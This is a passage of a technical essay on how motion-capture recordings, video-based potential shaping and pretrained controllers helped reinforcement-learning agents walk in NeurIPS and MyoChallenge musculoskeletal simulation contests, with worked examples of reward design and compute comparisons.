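From CMC's output, Rane discarded the excitations and kept the sequence of body and muscle states. He used these states as a target to copy and as starting positions.

He trained the policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy. The network was small, with two hidden layers of 312 units. For each muscle, it chose from a fixed set of excitation levels, which leaves fewer possibilities to search than a continuous range. With five levels, for example, a muscle can receive an excitation of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. *Training a Physics-Based Osseointegrated Transfemoral Amputee Model with a Reduced State Observation* (Ogum, 2022) used the same kind of output for a different amputee model.

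The reward weighted imitation at 0.7 and the goal at 0.3, as Peng and colleagues had done for their humanoid. The imitation term measured how closely the body's joint angles and joint speeds matched those in the clip, and the goal term measured how closely its velocity matched the requested one. Rane's chapter gives no formula for either term and refers readers to his public code. The weights alone don't show how strongly the recording influenced the policy, because a term that hardly changes has little effect even with a weight of 0.7.

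Rane found that the balance between the reward terms mattered a lot for learning. Ogum's thesis used weights of 0.9 for imitation and 0.1 for the goal, whereas De Vree and Carloni had earlier used 0.6 and 0.4 on a healthy model. According to Ogum, the policy with the more even weights quickly raised the goal term but was slower to learn a natural gait, because copying the recording takes much more complex muscle coordination. The two projects also defined their reward terms differently, so the weights may not be the whole explanation.

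At each step, Rane compared the body with the clip closest to the requested speed. This was the slow clip for requests below 1 metre per second, the fast clip for requests above 1.5, and the middle clip for anything between. At a requested speed of 1.45 metres per second, the body had to move 0.2 metres per second faster than the clip it was copying, so copying the clip perfectly would have reduced the goal reward.

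Despite this conflict, the policy learned to walk at a continuous range of speeds, including some not covered by the clips. It also learned to change speed while turning, although none of the clips contained a turn. Turning may have been easier than it sounds, because the angle of a knee doesn't depend on the direction a person is heading, so a reward for matching leg joints would barely discourage a turn.

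Each training episode began at a random moment in a random clip, a method known as reference state initialisation (RSI). Because CMC had estimated the muscle states, the simulator could start the body with its muscles already active. The clip then advanced by one frame per timestep. Unlike Peng and colleagues' policy, Rane's had no phase variable, so it had to infer its place in the stride from the state of the body. This was convenient in the contest, where there was no clip to synchronise with.

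### Standing still, again

To find out which parts of the method mattered, Rane trained one version without the imitation reward, one without RSI, and one with only the 1.25-metre-per-second clip, averaging three runs for each. He reported that removing either the imitation reward or RSI ruined performance. He didn't list the extra clips among the critical features, which suggests that they mattered less.

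The policies trained without RSI still scored fairly well because they had learned to stay mostly still. Standing still earns about 8,440 points an episode, while matching the target velocity perfectly from the first step and falling after eight seconds would earn about 8,000. A policy that is just learning to walk falls much sooner, so its score drops before it improves as it moves from standing to walking.

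RSI probably helped because it started the body past that dip. A body that starts mid-stride is moving at roughly the right speed, so it collects nearly the full goal reward from the first step. It also can't just stand still, because it would first have to stop without falling.

The imitation reward should also have discouraged standing still, but the runs without RSI included that reward and it didn't prevent the problem. One possible reason is that standing partly matches walking. A walking person's legs pass through fairly upright positions in every stride, so a body that stays up can keep collecting a modest reward for matching them. An early attempt at the full stride risks a fall, which would lose the remaining reward.

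The difference between walking and standing still is large enough that having only three runs per version hardly matters, even though reinforcement learning results can vary a lot from run to run. A bigger limitation is that the comparison without the imitation reward shows only that Rane's version of PPO needed recordings within his small computing budget. The task itself didn't require them, since nine other teams in the top ten trained bodies to move at the requested velocity without recordings.

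### How much computing did the recordings save?

Rane's policy passed 9,700 points after about 2.5 million samples, which took ten hours on a four-core desktop computer. Further training raised the score to 9,853. Kidziński and colleagues list 100 CPU-hours for Rane's whole effort and 130,000 for NNAISENSE's, the most in the top ten. If these figures, which the teams reported themselves, are accurate, NNAISENSE used 1,300 times as much CPU time as Rane.

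Much of that ratio has nothing to do with recordings, though. NNAISENSE used about 36,000 CPU-hours on its first stage, which ended with an average training score of 9,796. It used the remaining 93,000 or so to add another 156 points. Rane stopped well short of that level, where each additional point took far more compute.

The choice of algorithm also affects how much simulation is needed. PPO discards each batch of experience after a few updates. Many other teams used variants of DDPG, which usually need less simulation because they store old experience and learn from it repeatedly. Two of these teams described their computing in enough detail for a rough comparison with Rane.

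| Entry | Recordings | Algorithm | CPU-hours | Score reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rane (7th), first ten hours | Yes | PPO | 4 cores × 10 h = 40 | Above 9,700 |
| Rane, complete | Yes | PPO | About 100 | 9,853 |
| Jolly Roger (3rd), first ten hours | No | DDPG variant | 24 cores × 10 h = 240 | Above 9,900 |
| Aditya Bhatt (8th), one run | No | DDPG variant | 16–28 cores × 18 h = 290–500 | About 9,850 |
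| NNAISENSE (2nd), first stage | No | PPO | 36,000 | 9,796 |
| NNAISENSE, complete | No | PPO | 130,000 | 9,950 |

The numbers are only roughly comparable, because the teams used different processors and some scores come from training instead of the final test. Even so, a saving of a few orders of magnitude is hard to reconcile with Bhatt's row. He finished one point behind Rane in the contest. One of his training runs took 2 million simulator steps, fewer than Rane's, and used no human data. His final entry combined networks from more than one run, so it took more computation than the table shows, but nowhere near a thousand times as much as Rane's. Bhatt and Jolly Roger used perhaps two to five times as much processor time as Rane.

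Rane makes a similar claim in his thesis about what appears to be the same method, which he says is 900 times more sample-efficient than "a related technique based on pure reinforcement learning". As with the organisers' claim, a different comparison could give a much smaller number.

The gain from imitation looks substantial among teams that used PPO. Based on the settings NNAISENSE reported, each of its 50 parallel runs took about 40 million steps in the first stage, 16 times what Rane needed to score above 9,700. Rane's clips determined the gait in advance, so he didn't have to train dozens of policies to find one that walked well. His entry came second of the four PPO entries in the top ten, ahead of two that scored 9,813 and 9,809 without recordings.

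The recordings didn't give him the highest score, however. Firework won with 9,981, or 128 points more, without using any.

### Training without the recording

After the policy learned to walk, Rane removed the imitation term and continued training on the goal term alone. He describes the goal term only as agreement with the requested velocity, so it may have left out even the contest's small penalty for muscle effort. The final phase used the same kind of incomplete reward that had led NNAISENSE's policies to walk backward or hop on one leg.

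The score rose only slightly. Rane thought this might be because the recording included the normal rise and fall of a person's speed within each stride, which the contest's formula penalised. A forward swing of 0.2 metres per second either way lowers the score by 20 points an episode, and a sideways swing of 0.1 metres per second lowers it by another 5.

Rane's final policy lost 147 points in total. The penalty grows with the square of the swing, so the forward swing could explain the whole loss only if the pelvis sped up and slowed down by about 0.54 metres per second. At a requested speed of 1.25 metres per second, its speed would have ranged from about 0.7 to 1.8 within each stride, which is nothing like normal walking. So the conflict was real but probably minor.

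Most of the loss more likely came from the start of the episode. None of Rane's clips showed a person starting to walk from a standstill. Jolly Roger found that it lost most of its points while accelerating from rest and when the requested velocity had a large sideways component. The ninth-placed team estimated that it lost nearly 100 points to its own slow start. Rane thought recordings of people turning would have helped, but he had none during the competition.

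If Rane's explanation for the slight improvement is right, the score rose because the pelvis had started to move less like a person's. The recording was a better guide to human pelvis motion than the contest's formula, but the final phase trained the policy to follow the formula.

The rest of the gait stayed natural even though a stranger one could score higher, as NNAISENSE's backward walker did by about 100 points. The most likely reason is that policies tend to keep the gait they start with. That tendency had kept NNAISENSE's policies in odd gaits, but it would have helped Rane, whose policy started from a good one. The final phase may also have been too short for much to change, since his whole computing budget was small.

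A later experiment in Rane's thesis suggests that a gait learned from recordings can still change readily once the reward favours something else, although changing the gait was the purpose of that experiment. Rane took controllers trained on the movement of individual people, removed the constraints that kept them close to the recordings, and trained them to reduce the force on the inner side of the knee, which matters in osteoarthritis. The models found new ways of moving that lowered the force. When eight people tried to copy the patterns found for them, six reduced the load on their own knees.

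Rane wrote that the policies in his 2018 entry showed "natural walking behaviours", but his chapter includes no measured comparison with the recordings, so it is unknown how much the gait changed. Such a comparison would have taken little extra work because his training reward already used the human joint angles. He could have reported the average error before and after the final phase. Ogum did something similar four years later, comparing the average hip, knee and ankle angles of a trained amputee model with the data it had imitated.

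## Can videos of runners speed up learning without changing the goal?

Rane's imitation reward helped his policy learn to walk, but it also competed with the goal of matching the requested speed. In theory, potential-based shaping can use a recording without this conflict. It adds reward when the body moves closer to the recorded pose and subtracts reward when it moves away. These additions and subtractions balance out, so the best policy under the original reward is still the best policy.

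Malysheva, Kudenko and Shpilman (2020), in *Learning to Run with Potential-Based Reward Shaping and Demonstrations from Video Data*, tried this on the 2017 running task, using leg positions from online videos. They did the study after the 2017 contest ended, not as an entry, and the contest's task excluded experimental data anyway. They presented it at a conference in Singapore in November 2018. All three also belonged to jbr, which Kidziński and colleagues list in sixth place in 2018.

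### From a video to a potential

The researchers used three videos of running, one each of a person, a cartoon character and a computer game character. They marked the positions of both knees and both feet by hand, relative to the pelvis, at four moments in every half step. This gave eight numbers per moment, or 32 per half step. They then rescaled the positions to fit the simulated body.

Tracking points on a runner's body in video takes far less work than motion capture. Two coordinates per point were enough for the 2017 contest because its simulated body couldn't move sideways. The 3D bodies in later contests would have needed more.

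The next step turns the positions into a potential, $\Phi$, a number that depends on the state of the body. Here it is higher when the legs are closer to their positions in the video. Malysheva and colleagues tried three formulas, applying each to every knee and foot and adding up the results. In these formulas, $dx$ and $dy$ are the horizontal and vertical distances from the target.

| Formula | Value at 50 cm ($dx = 0.3$, $dy = 0.4$) | Value at 5 cm ($dx = 0.03$, $dy = 0.04$) |
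|---|---|---|
| $1/(dx + dy)$ | 1.4 | 14 |
| $1/\sqrt{dx^2 + dy^2}$ | 2 | 20 |
| $1/(dx^2 + dy^2)$ | 4 | 400 |

The last formula worked best. It is also by far the steepest, since moving one foot from 50 to 5 centimetres away raises the potential by 396. A body running at 4 metres per second covers only 0.04 metres in a simulation step, so a bonus that large could outweigh the reward for running, depending on how the bonus is applied.

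### Why the best policy stays the same

Extra rewards for progress can easily change what a policy learns. In the course slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) describes an experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm in which an agent learned to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but didn't punish it for riding away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, collecting the reward on every lap.

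Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that can't be exploited like this. For a step from state $s$ to state $s'$, it is

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. A reward that arrives $k$ steps from now is multiplied by $\gamma^k$, so later rewards count for less. Ng and colleagues proved that adding $F$ to the reward leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged for any potential. They also proved that any other change of this type, apart from rescaling the whole reward, may produce a suboptimal policy unless the designer knows more about the task.

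The proof comes down to adding up the rewards of an episode. Suppose the body passes through states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_N$ and earns task rewards $r_0, \dots, r_{N-1}$. With shaping, its discounted total is

$$\sum_{i=0}^{N-1} \gamma^i \big(r_i + \gamma\,\Phi(s_{i+1}) - \Phi(s_i)\big) = \sum_{i=0}^{N-1} \gamma^i r_i + \gamma^N \Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Every potential between the first and the last cancels. For example, the first step adds $\gamma\,\Phi(s_1)$ and the second step subtracts the same amount. The starting potential $\Phi(s_0)$ remains, but it doesn't depend on the policy's actions. If the potential at the end is zero, shaping lowers the total of every path from the same start by the same amount.

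A three-step example with $\gamma = 0.9$ shows the cancellation. On one path, the legs move like those in the video, while the other path is odd but covers more ground on its last step. Both paths start at a potential of 2 and end at 0.

| | Human-like path | Odd path |
|---|---|---|
| Task rewards | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 2 |
| Potentials from start to end | 2, 5, 8, 0 | 2, 1, 1, 0 |
| Shaping rewards | 2.5, 2.2, −8 | −1.1, −0.1, −1 |
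| Discounted task total | 2.71 | 3.52 |
| Discounted shaping total | −2 | −2 |
| Combined total | 0.71 | 1.52 |

The odd path is ahead by 0.81 with or without shaping. The human-like path collects much more reward in the first two steps and loses that advantage in the last step, but an untrained policy can learn from the early reward long before it learns what happens later.

The same arithmetic removes the incentive to stand still in a fairly good pose, which may have been a problem in Rane's runs. A body that stays at potential $\Phi$ receives $\gamma\Phi - \Phi$ at each step, or $-0.1\,\Phi$ in this example, whereas an ordinary imitation reward would keep giving it positive reward for holding the pose.

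### When the body falls

The term $\gamma^N \Phi(s_N)$ disappears only if the potential is zero in the final state. In the 2017 task, an episode ended after ten seconds or when the pelvis dropped below 0.65 metres, so the final state depended heavily on the policy.

Grześ (2017) showed in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* that a nonzero potential at the end of an episode can change which policy an agent learns. In his example, an agent can finish in a state worth 100 points with a potential of 10, or in a state worth nothing with a potential of 1,000. With $\gamma = 0.9$, shaping makes the first state worth $100 + 9 = 109$ on the final step and the second worth 900, so the agent learns to prefer the second.

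The runners in the table could be misled in the same way. Suppose both paths end in a fall, and the designer leaves the final potentials at 8 for the human-like path and 1 for the odd one. The human-like path gains $0.9^3 \times 8 = 5.83$ and the odd path only 0.73. The totals become 6.54 and 2.25, so the slower path now scores higher because the body fell in a pose with a higher potential.

Inverse-distance potentials are prone to this because they never reach zero. The knee and foot positions are also measured relative to the pelvis, so a body can sink towards the ground while its legs stay close to their positions in the video. If both knees and both feet are 10 centimetres from their targets, the steepest formula gives a potential of 400. A fall after ten decisions would then leave a bonus of $0.9^{10} \times 400$, or about 139. For comparison, a body that ran at 4 metres per second forever,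 choosing a new action every three simulation steps, would earn a discounted total of about 1.2 metres.

Grześ fixes this by setting the potential to zero at whatever state ends the episode, including one where time has run out. The shaping reward on the last step then subtracts the potential of the state before it. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents this rule as the standard convention when it states the theorem. Another fixed value generally wouldn't work, because it would be multiplied by $\gamma^N$, which depends on how long the body stays up.

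Malysheva and colleagues cite the original theorem but don't say what potential they used after a fall. Their agents learned to run, so the bonus for falling evidently didn't dominate training, but this doesn't show that the optimal policy was unchanged.

The 1999 theorem assumes a fixed potential, but here the potential changes because the target pose moves with the runner in the video. In *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, Devlin and Kudenko (2012) extended the theorem to potentials that change over time, provided that the reward uses each state's potential at the moment the body was in that state. Kudenko also co-authored the video study.

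The discount factor in $F$ must also match the one used in training, which was 0.9 in the video study. At that setting, a metre gained one second from now counts for about 3% of a metre gained immediately, even if discounting applies only once per three-step decision. The official score counted every metre equally. Shaping therefore preserves the discounted training goal, which already differs from the goal of the contest.

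### How much faster did it learn?

Malysheva and colleagues compared the shaped agent with a strong baseline. Both used DDPG. The baseline combined several methods from *Learning to Run challenge solutions* (2018), in which teams from the 2017 contest described their entries:

- 71 extra inputs, including positions relative to the pelvis, velocities and accelerations
- mirrored copies of each episode, so that experience with one leg also trained the other
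- each chosen action repeated three times, which cut the number of decisions to compute
- lower numerical precision, for faster computation

They also tried five network designs and kept the best one, which had five layers of 128 neurons. They say the baseline learned much faster than the winning 2017 entry, but they don't describe an experiment that compares the two directly.

After 12 hours of training, the agent shaped by the human video ran twice as fast as the baseline, and it still had a clear advantage after 24 hours. The paper's text gives no speeds in metres per second, only relative results. Each experiment was repeated five times.

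The researchers chose the video and the formula because they had performed best in earlier comparisons. This probably makes the final result look slightly better than it should, but a twofold difference is too large to dismiss for that reason. The human video also worked better than the cartoon and the computer game, but the researchers used only one video of each kind, so the difference could be due to the particular clip.

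The advantage at 24 hours is a sign that training was unfinished. If shaping left the optimum unchanged and both agents had reached it, they would have run equally well. Malysheva and colleagues similarly expected all the agents in their comparison of the videos to reach the same performance given much more time.

They also tested a poor demonstration. It came from a simulated runner, the baseline agent after 12 hours of training, although the abstract describes the test as overcoming bad running in videos. They recorded the positions of this agent's knees and feet and used them to shape the reward of a new agent.

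The new agent performed about as well as the baseline after 12 hours of training, and more than twice as well as the runner it had learned from after 20 hours. So the poor demonstration didn't keep the agent from surpassing it, but there is little sign that it helped either. With the human video, an agent had performed twice as well as the same baseline after 12 hours.

We would expect this result from the theorem, but it isn't a strong test, because an agent with an ordinary imitation reward can also outrun its demonstrator if the reward for speed is large enough. Testing the difference between the two kinds of reward would require a third agent, trained on the same poor demonstration with an ordinary imitation reward.

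*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compares potential-based with ordinary shaping on a humanoid robot learning to run in three dimensions. Potential-based shaping sped up learning only slightly. Its main advantage was that it was much less sensitive to how the designers tuned the extra rewards. The large gain in the video study therefore probably came in large part from the information in the video, or from how slowly the baseline learned, and other potentials may not produce a similar gain.

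The choice of potential should matter so much because, as Klassen points out, learning would be easy if the potential of each state equalled the total reward that the best policy could still collect from there. A potential based on a video is a rough guess at that total. It relies on the assumption that a body with its legs placed like a good runner's is about to cover a lot of ground, so a video of a poor runner gives a worse guess. Wiewiora shows in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for some simpler learning algorithms, a fixed potential has exactly the same effect as changing the learner's initial estimates of what its actions are worth.

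### Does the runner become more human?

If the conditions hold, shaping can't make the optimal policy more humanlike than the training reward already does. It preserves the difference in total reward between any two policies from the same start, as with the 0.81 in the example. If hopping scores one point more than walking before shaping, it still does afterward, and if the two are tied, they stay tied. This is true whichever video is used and however large the potential is.

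An ordinary imitation term rewards the body at every step for being close to the recording and never subtracts that reward later, so a slower but more human gait can earn the highest total reward. If the designer in the three-step example used the potentials themselves as rewards, the human-like path would score higher, 14.91 to 5.42.

Shaping therefore helps when the search gets stuck. If gaits that earn a high official score happen to look human, a video can help the policy find them sooner.

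If training stops before reaching the optimum, a shaped agent could also have a more human gait than an unshaped one, because the video draws early learning towards human leg positions. Further training could still replace that gait with a faster one.

Malysheva and colleagues measured how well their agents ran but didn't measure how natural they looked. They could have checked the legs with data they already had, because the potential depends on how far each knee and foot is from its position in the video. Comparing the average distance for the shaped agent and the baseline would have shown whether shaping brought the legs closer to the human runner's. The comparison would not have measured the angle of the trunk, since the researchers took only knee and foot positions from the video.

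## How did motion capture help teams in the MyoChallenge walking tracks of 2023 and 2024?

Rane's clips and the running videos covered a few strides on level ground, but in the 2024 MyoChallenge a body with one motor-driven prosthetic leg had to cross slopes, stairs and rough ground. MSKBioDyn, a team from the South Korean university KAIST, won that locomotion track using motion recordings of 120 people. In their poster on the contest, Wang and colleagues credit human motion data with making a gait easier to find and helping it carry over to new terrain.

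There are good reasons to expect recordings to help on this task, but it's unclear how much they contributed to the win because the teams also differed in other ways. The published results for the 2023 track, a game of tag, don't show whether the leading teams used recordings.

### A leg without muscles

The 2024 prosthesis began above the knee, which left the body with 54 muscles, down from 80 in the intact legs used in 2023. If the 80 were split evenly between the legs, the intact leg kept 40 and the other kept 14. Rane's model had lost only three muscles.

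The policy sends excitations to the muscles, but it can't command the prosthetic knee and ankle. A separate controller moves those joints, according to *MyoChallenge-2024 Documentations*, the manual for the contest's simulation software, MyoSuite. This controller divides each stride into four phases, two with the foot on the ground and two with it in the air. It switches phase when a measurement, such as the load on the leg or the knee angle, crosses a threshold.

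Within a phase, each motor behaves like a damped spring. The usual formula for the torque of such a motor is

$$\tau = k\,(\theta_{target} - \theta) - b\,\dot\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the joint angle, $\dot\theta$ is its speed, $k$ is the stiffness and $b$ is the damping. For example, with a stiffness of 50 newton-metres per radian, a knee that is at rest 0.4 radians from its target receives a torque of 20 newton-metres.

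The organisers expected teams to adjust these settings. Each phase has up to six spring settings and five thresholds, and a team could upload four complete sets and switch between them during an episode. That makes as many as 176 numbers to choose, although some phases don't use every setting or threshold.

The policy receives the force in the socket, where the remaining thigh meets the prosthesis, and the state of the rest of the body, but not the angles, speeds or torques of the prosthetic joints. It also receives a code for the terrain type (flat, hilly, rough or stairs) and a 10 × 10 grid of ground heights around the body.

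This arrangement complicates imitation. A recording of someone with two intact legs shows how a knee and an ankle move, but the policy can move the prosthetic ones only indirectly, by swinging the thigh or changing the controller's settings. Including those joints in the imitation reward partly penalises the policy for what the prosthesis does, while leaving them out means the recording gives no direct guidance on how far the prosthetic knee should bend.

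Knee bend matters a lot on stairs. Suppose the thigh and shin are each 42 centimetres long. Bending the knee by 30 degrees shortens the distance from hip to ankle by about 3 centimetres, and bending it by 60 degrees shortens it by about 11. If a prosthetic knee bends too little, the walker has to raise the foot some other way, for example by lifting the hip or swinging the leg out to the side. People with two intact legs rarely need either movement, so ordinary motion-capture recordings may contain few examples of them.

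Teams could still use the prosthetic joint angles in the training reward. MyoSuite encourages entrants to add quantities for computing rewards, but warns that information taken directly from the simulator may be unavailable when the organisers evaluate an entry. Teams could therefore train a policy with a reward based on the prosthetic knee angle, as long as the finished policy didn't need that angle as an input.

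### Why distance is a poor teacher on stairs

The full track was 100 metres long, with 20 metres of flat ground followed by 80 metres of increasingly difficult terrain. An entry had to walk at least 20 metres without falling to qualify for the ranking. The main score was the average distance over several episodes.

A simple calculation shows why a policy trained on distance alone would rarely practise on the harder terrain. Assume each step covers 0.7 metres and carries the same risk of a fall, which ends the attempt.

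| Chance of falling at each step | Chance of completing the flat 20 m | Average distance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 6 m |
| 2% | 56% | 32 m |
| 1% | 75% | 53 m |
| 0.5% | 86% | 71 m |

A policy with a one-in-ten chance of falling at each step reaches the harder terrain in only about one attempt in twenty. That chance is presumably higher on stairs and rough ground, so the policy would get even less practice there than the table indicates.

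Once the body reaches a staircase, the distance it covers gives little information about what to change. If a stair is 15 centimetres high, a foot lifted 5 centimetres and a foot lifted 14 centimetres both hit the front of it. The body covers about the same distance both times, although the second attempt is much closer to clearing the stair.

An imitation reward can distinguish the two attempts. With the formula that Peng and colleagues used for hands and feet, the reward is 0.67 of its maximum when a foot is 10 centimetres from its recorded position and 0.90 when it is 5 centimetres away. The reward therefore rises before the foot has cleared a stair. MSKBioDyn needn't have used this formula to benefit, since most tracking rewards rise gradually in the same way.

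Recordings also show how posture changes with the terrain. People bend the hip and knee more when climbing stairs than when walking on level ground, and lean forward when walking uphill. A distance reward would reinforce these changes only after the simulated body had made them and travelled farther as a result.

Reference state initialisation also lets a training episode begin halfway up a staircase, so the body can practise climbing before it can walk 20 metres. The designers have to position the body so that its feet meet the simulated stairs, which they don't need to do on flat ground.

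The number of muscles makes the search harder still. By default, the contest software converts each output of the policy, $x$, from a range of −1 to 1 into an excitation:

$$\text{excitation} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-5(x - 0.5)}}$$

An output of 0 gives an excitation of about 0.08, and an output of 1 gives 0.92. Outputs near zero, which are common in an untrained network, therefore leave the muscles barely active. Adding random variation helps only to a limited extent, because muscles on opposite sides of a joint tend to cancel each other out. If the muscles are equally strong and vary independently, quadrupling their number halves the typical random torque as a share of the joint's full strength.

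In their slides on the contest, Wang and colleagues say that recordings ease two problems, search and credit assignment. Search means finding a good movement at all. Credit assignment means working out which earlier commands led to a later success or failure. If a policy sends commands 100 times a second, it sends 5,400 separate excitations in a one-second stride. If the foot then catches on a stair, a reward for distance doesn't show which excitations caused the failure. A reward for matching the recorded pose drops as soon as the knee starts to lag behind the recording, which is much sooner after the commands that caused the lag.

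### Recordings for most of the terrain

MSKBioDyn's data set contained full-body kinematics of 120 people walking on flat ground, stairs and slopes in various styles. It included kinds of walking that the KIT-Locomotion set doesn't list among its categories. Having many walkers should also help, because a policy that copies only one person may learn movements that suit that person's build but not the simulated body's.

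The recordings closely match three of the contest's four terrain types (flat, hilly and stairs), but the organisers' description of the data doesn't mention the fourth, rough ground. Rough ground is therefore the most useful terrain for testing their claim that strategies learned from human motion generalise to "unseen terrains and tasks". A policy could succeed on the stairs largely by copying the recordings, but to cross rough ground well it would have to adapt what it had learned on other terrain.

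Even the stairs required some adaptation of the recorded motion, unless the simulated stairs had the same dimensions as the recorded ones. If the recorded stairs were 28 centimetres deep and the simulated ones 30, a body that copied each stride exactly would fall 2 centimetres further behind with every stair, and after five stairs its foot would land 10 centimetres from the intended place. To stay on the stairs, the policy has to use the grid of ground heights and depart from the recording.

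The policy also had to depart from the recordings because they covered the whole body, while the contest model had muscles only in its legs. People swing their arms partly to counter the twisting caused by their legs, so a body that can't do this has to deal with the twist another way. A perfect match was therefore neither possible nor desirable, and the reward had to leave the policy some freedom.

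For this reason, I doubt the organisers' claim that a small amount of motion data removes "the need for reward engineering". Designers still have to balance imitation against the goal, which Rane found important even on flat ground. But recordings can spare them the considerable work of writing separate rewards for knee lift, trunk angle and foot placement on every terrain.

### What first place can show

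Wang and colleagues report that the techniques used in the 2024 contest, including imitation learning, beat the organisers' baseline by a factor of ten. That figure covers the whole competition, including a separate track in which a muscle-driven arm passed objects to a prosthetic one, so it doesn't measure how much motion capture helped with walking.

No entry could travel more than 100 metres, so a baseline controller beaten tenfold in distance could have averaged at most 10 metres, which is halfway along the flat section. Beating such a controller would show that an entry could walk, but many methods other than imitation might achieve the same.

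A comparison with other strong entries would be more informative, but those entries differed in more than their data. Every team had to handle the prosthesis, and a team with better knee settings could travel farther with the same muscle policy. Teams could also vary these settings by terrain. They chose their own learning algorithms and training schedules, and some probably had more computing power.

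MSKBioDyn had also come second in the 2023 locomotion track, so it already had experience with the contest's muscle-driven legs. The recordings may well have been the main reason it won in 2024, but the ranking doesn't show how much that experience contributed.

To isolate the effect of the recordings, a team would need to train three policies with the same algorithm, computing time and prosthesis settings: one without recordings, one with flat-ground recordings only, and one with the full set. If the third policy did better than the second mainly on stairs and slopes, the recordings of those terrains would be the likely reason. If the second did almost as well as the third, most of the benefit would have come from learning to walk at all.

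The ranking gives even less information about whether the winning gait looked human. MyoSuite lists four criteria, in this order:

1. average distance
2. average completion time
3. joint "pain", meaning the average torque from bending joints too far
4. total muscle activation

The organisers' slides give a shorter list, with distance first and muscular effort second. Neither list includes any comparison with human movement.

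Under the four-part rule, each criterion counts only if teams are tied on the previous one. Two teams are unlikely to tie on average distance unless both complete the whole track in every episode. Otherwise, a team that averaged one centimetre more would win however much it strained its joints. Pain and effort would therefore usually not have affected the 2024 ranking, whereas in 2018 the effort penalty, though tiny, was part of every score.

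A separate Physiology Award made these measures more important. MyoChallenge describes it as a prize for the best-scoring team on the running task with the highest physiological metric. LocoUSCD, a team from the University of California, San Diego, won it, while MSKBioDyn won the locomotion award.

If the organisers judged the prize purely on joint pain or muscle activation, the entry trained on human recordings was not the best on that measure, which can happen even when a body copies human joint angles well. But the organisers may also have wanted to spread the prizes among several teams, so the award is only weak evidence that MSKBioDyn's gait was hard on the body.

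### Chasing and evading in 2023

The 2023 game of tag depended more on reacting to an opponent than on crossing difficult terrain. Massimo Sartori, one of the organisers, summarised the rules as "The fastest player wins" and said it was hard to make the model walk and turn without falling over (University of Twente, *UT researchers seek the digital brain that plays the best game*, 2023).

The contest had two phases, and the second required policies to cope with more variation. The leaderboard on the MyoChallenge page gives these results for the top two teams:

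| Team | Time, Phase 1 | Points, Phase 1 | Time, Phase 2 | Points, Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GaitNet (1st) | 3.21 | 0.98 | 11.07 | 0.64 |
| MSKBioDyn (2nd) | 10.19 | 0.61 | 11.09 | 0.20 |

In the second phase, GaitNet earned about three times as many points as MSKBioDyn. Their average times were almost identical, so GaitNet's lead can't have come from a faster average time. GaitNet earned about one third fewer points than in the first phase, and MSKBioDyn about two thirds fewer. The leaderboard also had a column for an overall score, but none for resemblance to human movement.

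The page has no information on whether either team used motion capture. Recordings of people walking and turning could have helped with the part of the task that Sartori described as difficult. They would have helped less with deciding where to go, because a person recorded walking alone isn't responding to anyone. A team could have used recordings to train a policy to walk and then taught it to chase, but the results don't show whether anyone did.

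Entrants didn't necessarily have to start from scratch, whether or not they used motion-capture recordings. The contest page says MyoSuite provided trained policies for some of its tasks, along with the code to reproduce them. The page doesn't say whether any leading team built on one.

The winner's name suggests another possible source, Park's *Generative GaitNet*, though the shared name doesn't establish that the team used it. The paper describes a pretrained controller for a full-body model with 304 muscles. Its training covered variations in body proportions, bone deformities and muscle weakness, as well as different strides and step rates. Such a controller would have been a promising starting point for a game of tag, although it would have needed changes to work with 80 muscles.

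## How did a policy trained on human walking learn a penalty kick in 2025?

GaitNet's link to an earlier pretrained controller is a guess based on its name, but the soccer track of MyoChallenge 2025 offers a much clearer case. The winning team, Servette MyoClub, started from a policy that could already imitate human walking and had been trained on recordings that contained no kicks. Wang and colleagues give the reward the team used at each stage from that policy to the finished kick.

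The policy was KINESIS, which Simos and colleagues trained on the 1.8 hours of walking, turning and running in the KIT-Locomotion set. They also describe the soccer entry as their own, so the team was reusing a system it had trained itself.

### Three experts and a gate

Simos and colleagues trained KINESIS on three versions of one body. The simplest has 80 leg muscles and a rigid upper body, the next adds six abdominal muscles, and the largest has a detailed back and 290 muscles in total. The contest also used a body with 290 muscles.

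Thirty times a second, the policy receives the body's state and the recorded person's next pose, and sends a command to every muscle. For the largest body, the input is 453 numbers. Because the input already includes the next pose, the policy doesn't need a clock to track its place in a clip, which later let the team steer it without a recording.

Most of the reward depends on position:

$$r^{pos} = \exp\Big(-200 \sum_i \lVert \mathbf{p}_i - \hat{\mathbf{p}}_i \rVert^2\Big)$$

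Here $\mathbf{p}_i$ is the position of a point on the simulated body, in metres, and $\hat{\mathbf{p}}_i$ is its position in the recording. The largest body has eight such points: the head, the pelvis, and both knees, ankles and toes. If only one point is out of place, the term falls to 0.61 at an error of 5 centimetres, 0.14 at 10 and 0.01 at 15, and beyond 15 centimetres the training episode ends. A similar term compares velocities. The position term has a weight of 0.6 and the velocity term 0.2.

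The rest of the reward penalises muscle activation and can include a bonus for an upright pelvis. The two papers report different weights for these terms for the 290-muscle body. Simos and colleagues list 0.2 for the penalty and no bonus, whereas Wang and colleagues list 0.1 for each.

It is hard to train one network on every clip, because learning one movement may make it worse at another. Simos and colleagues therefore trained a first expert on the whole set until its success rate stopped rising. They then trained a copy of that expert, starting from its current weights, on only the clips it still failed. They repeated this until no failed clips remained, a procedure called hard negative mining.

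They then froze the experts and trained a gate, a smaller network that receives the same input and assigns each expert a probability. At every step, the gate draws one expert at random according to those probabilities, and that expert controls the muscles. Three experts were enough for each body.

To test the result, they used 108 clips that they had kept out of training:

| Body | Muscles | Clips completed | Frames imitated | Average position error |
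|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legs | 80 | 94.1% | 98.0% | 43.0 mm |
| Legs and abdomen | 86 | 95.7% | 98.6% | 44.2 mm |
| Legs and back | 290 | 96.9% | 99.4% | 42.8 mm |

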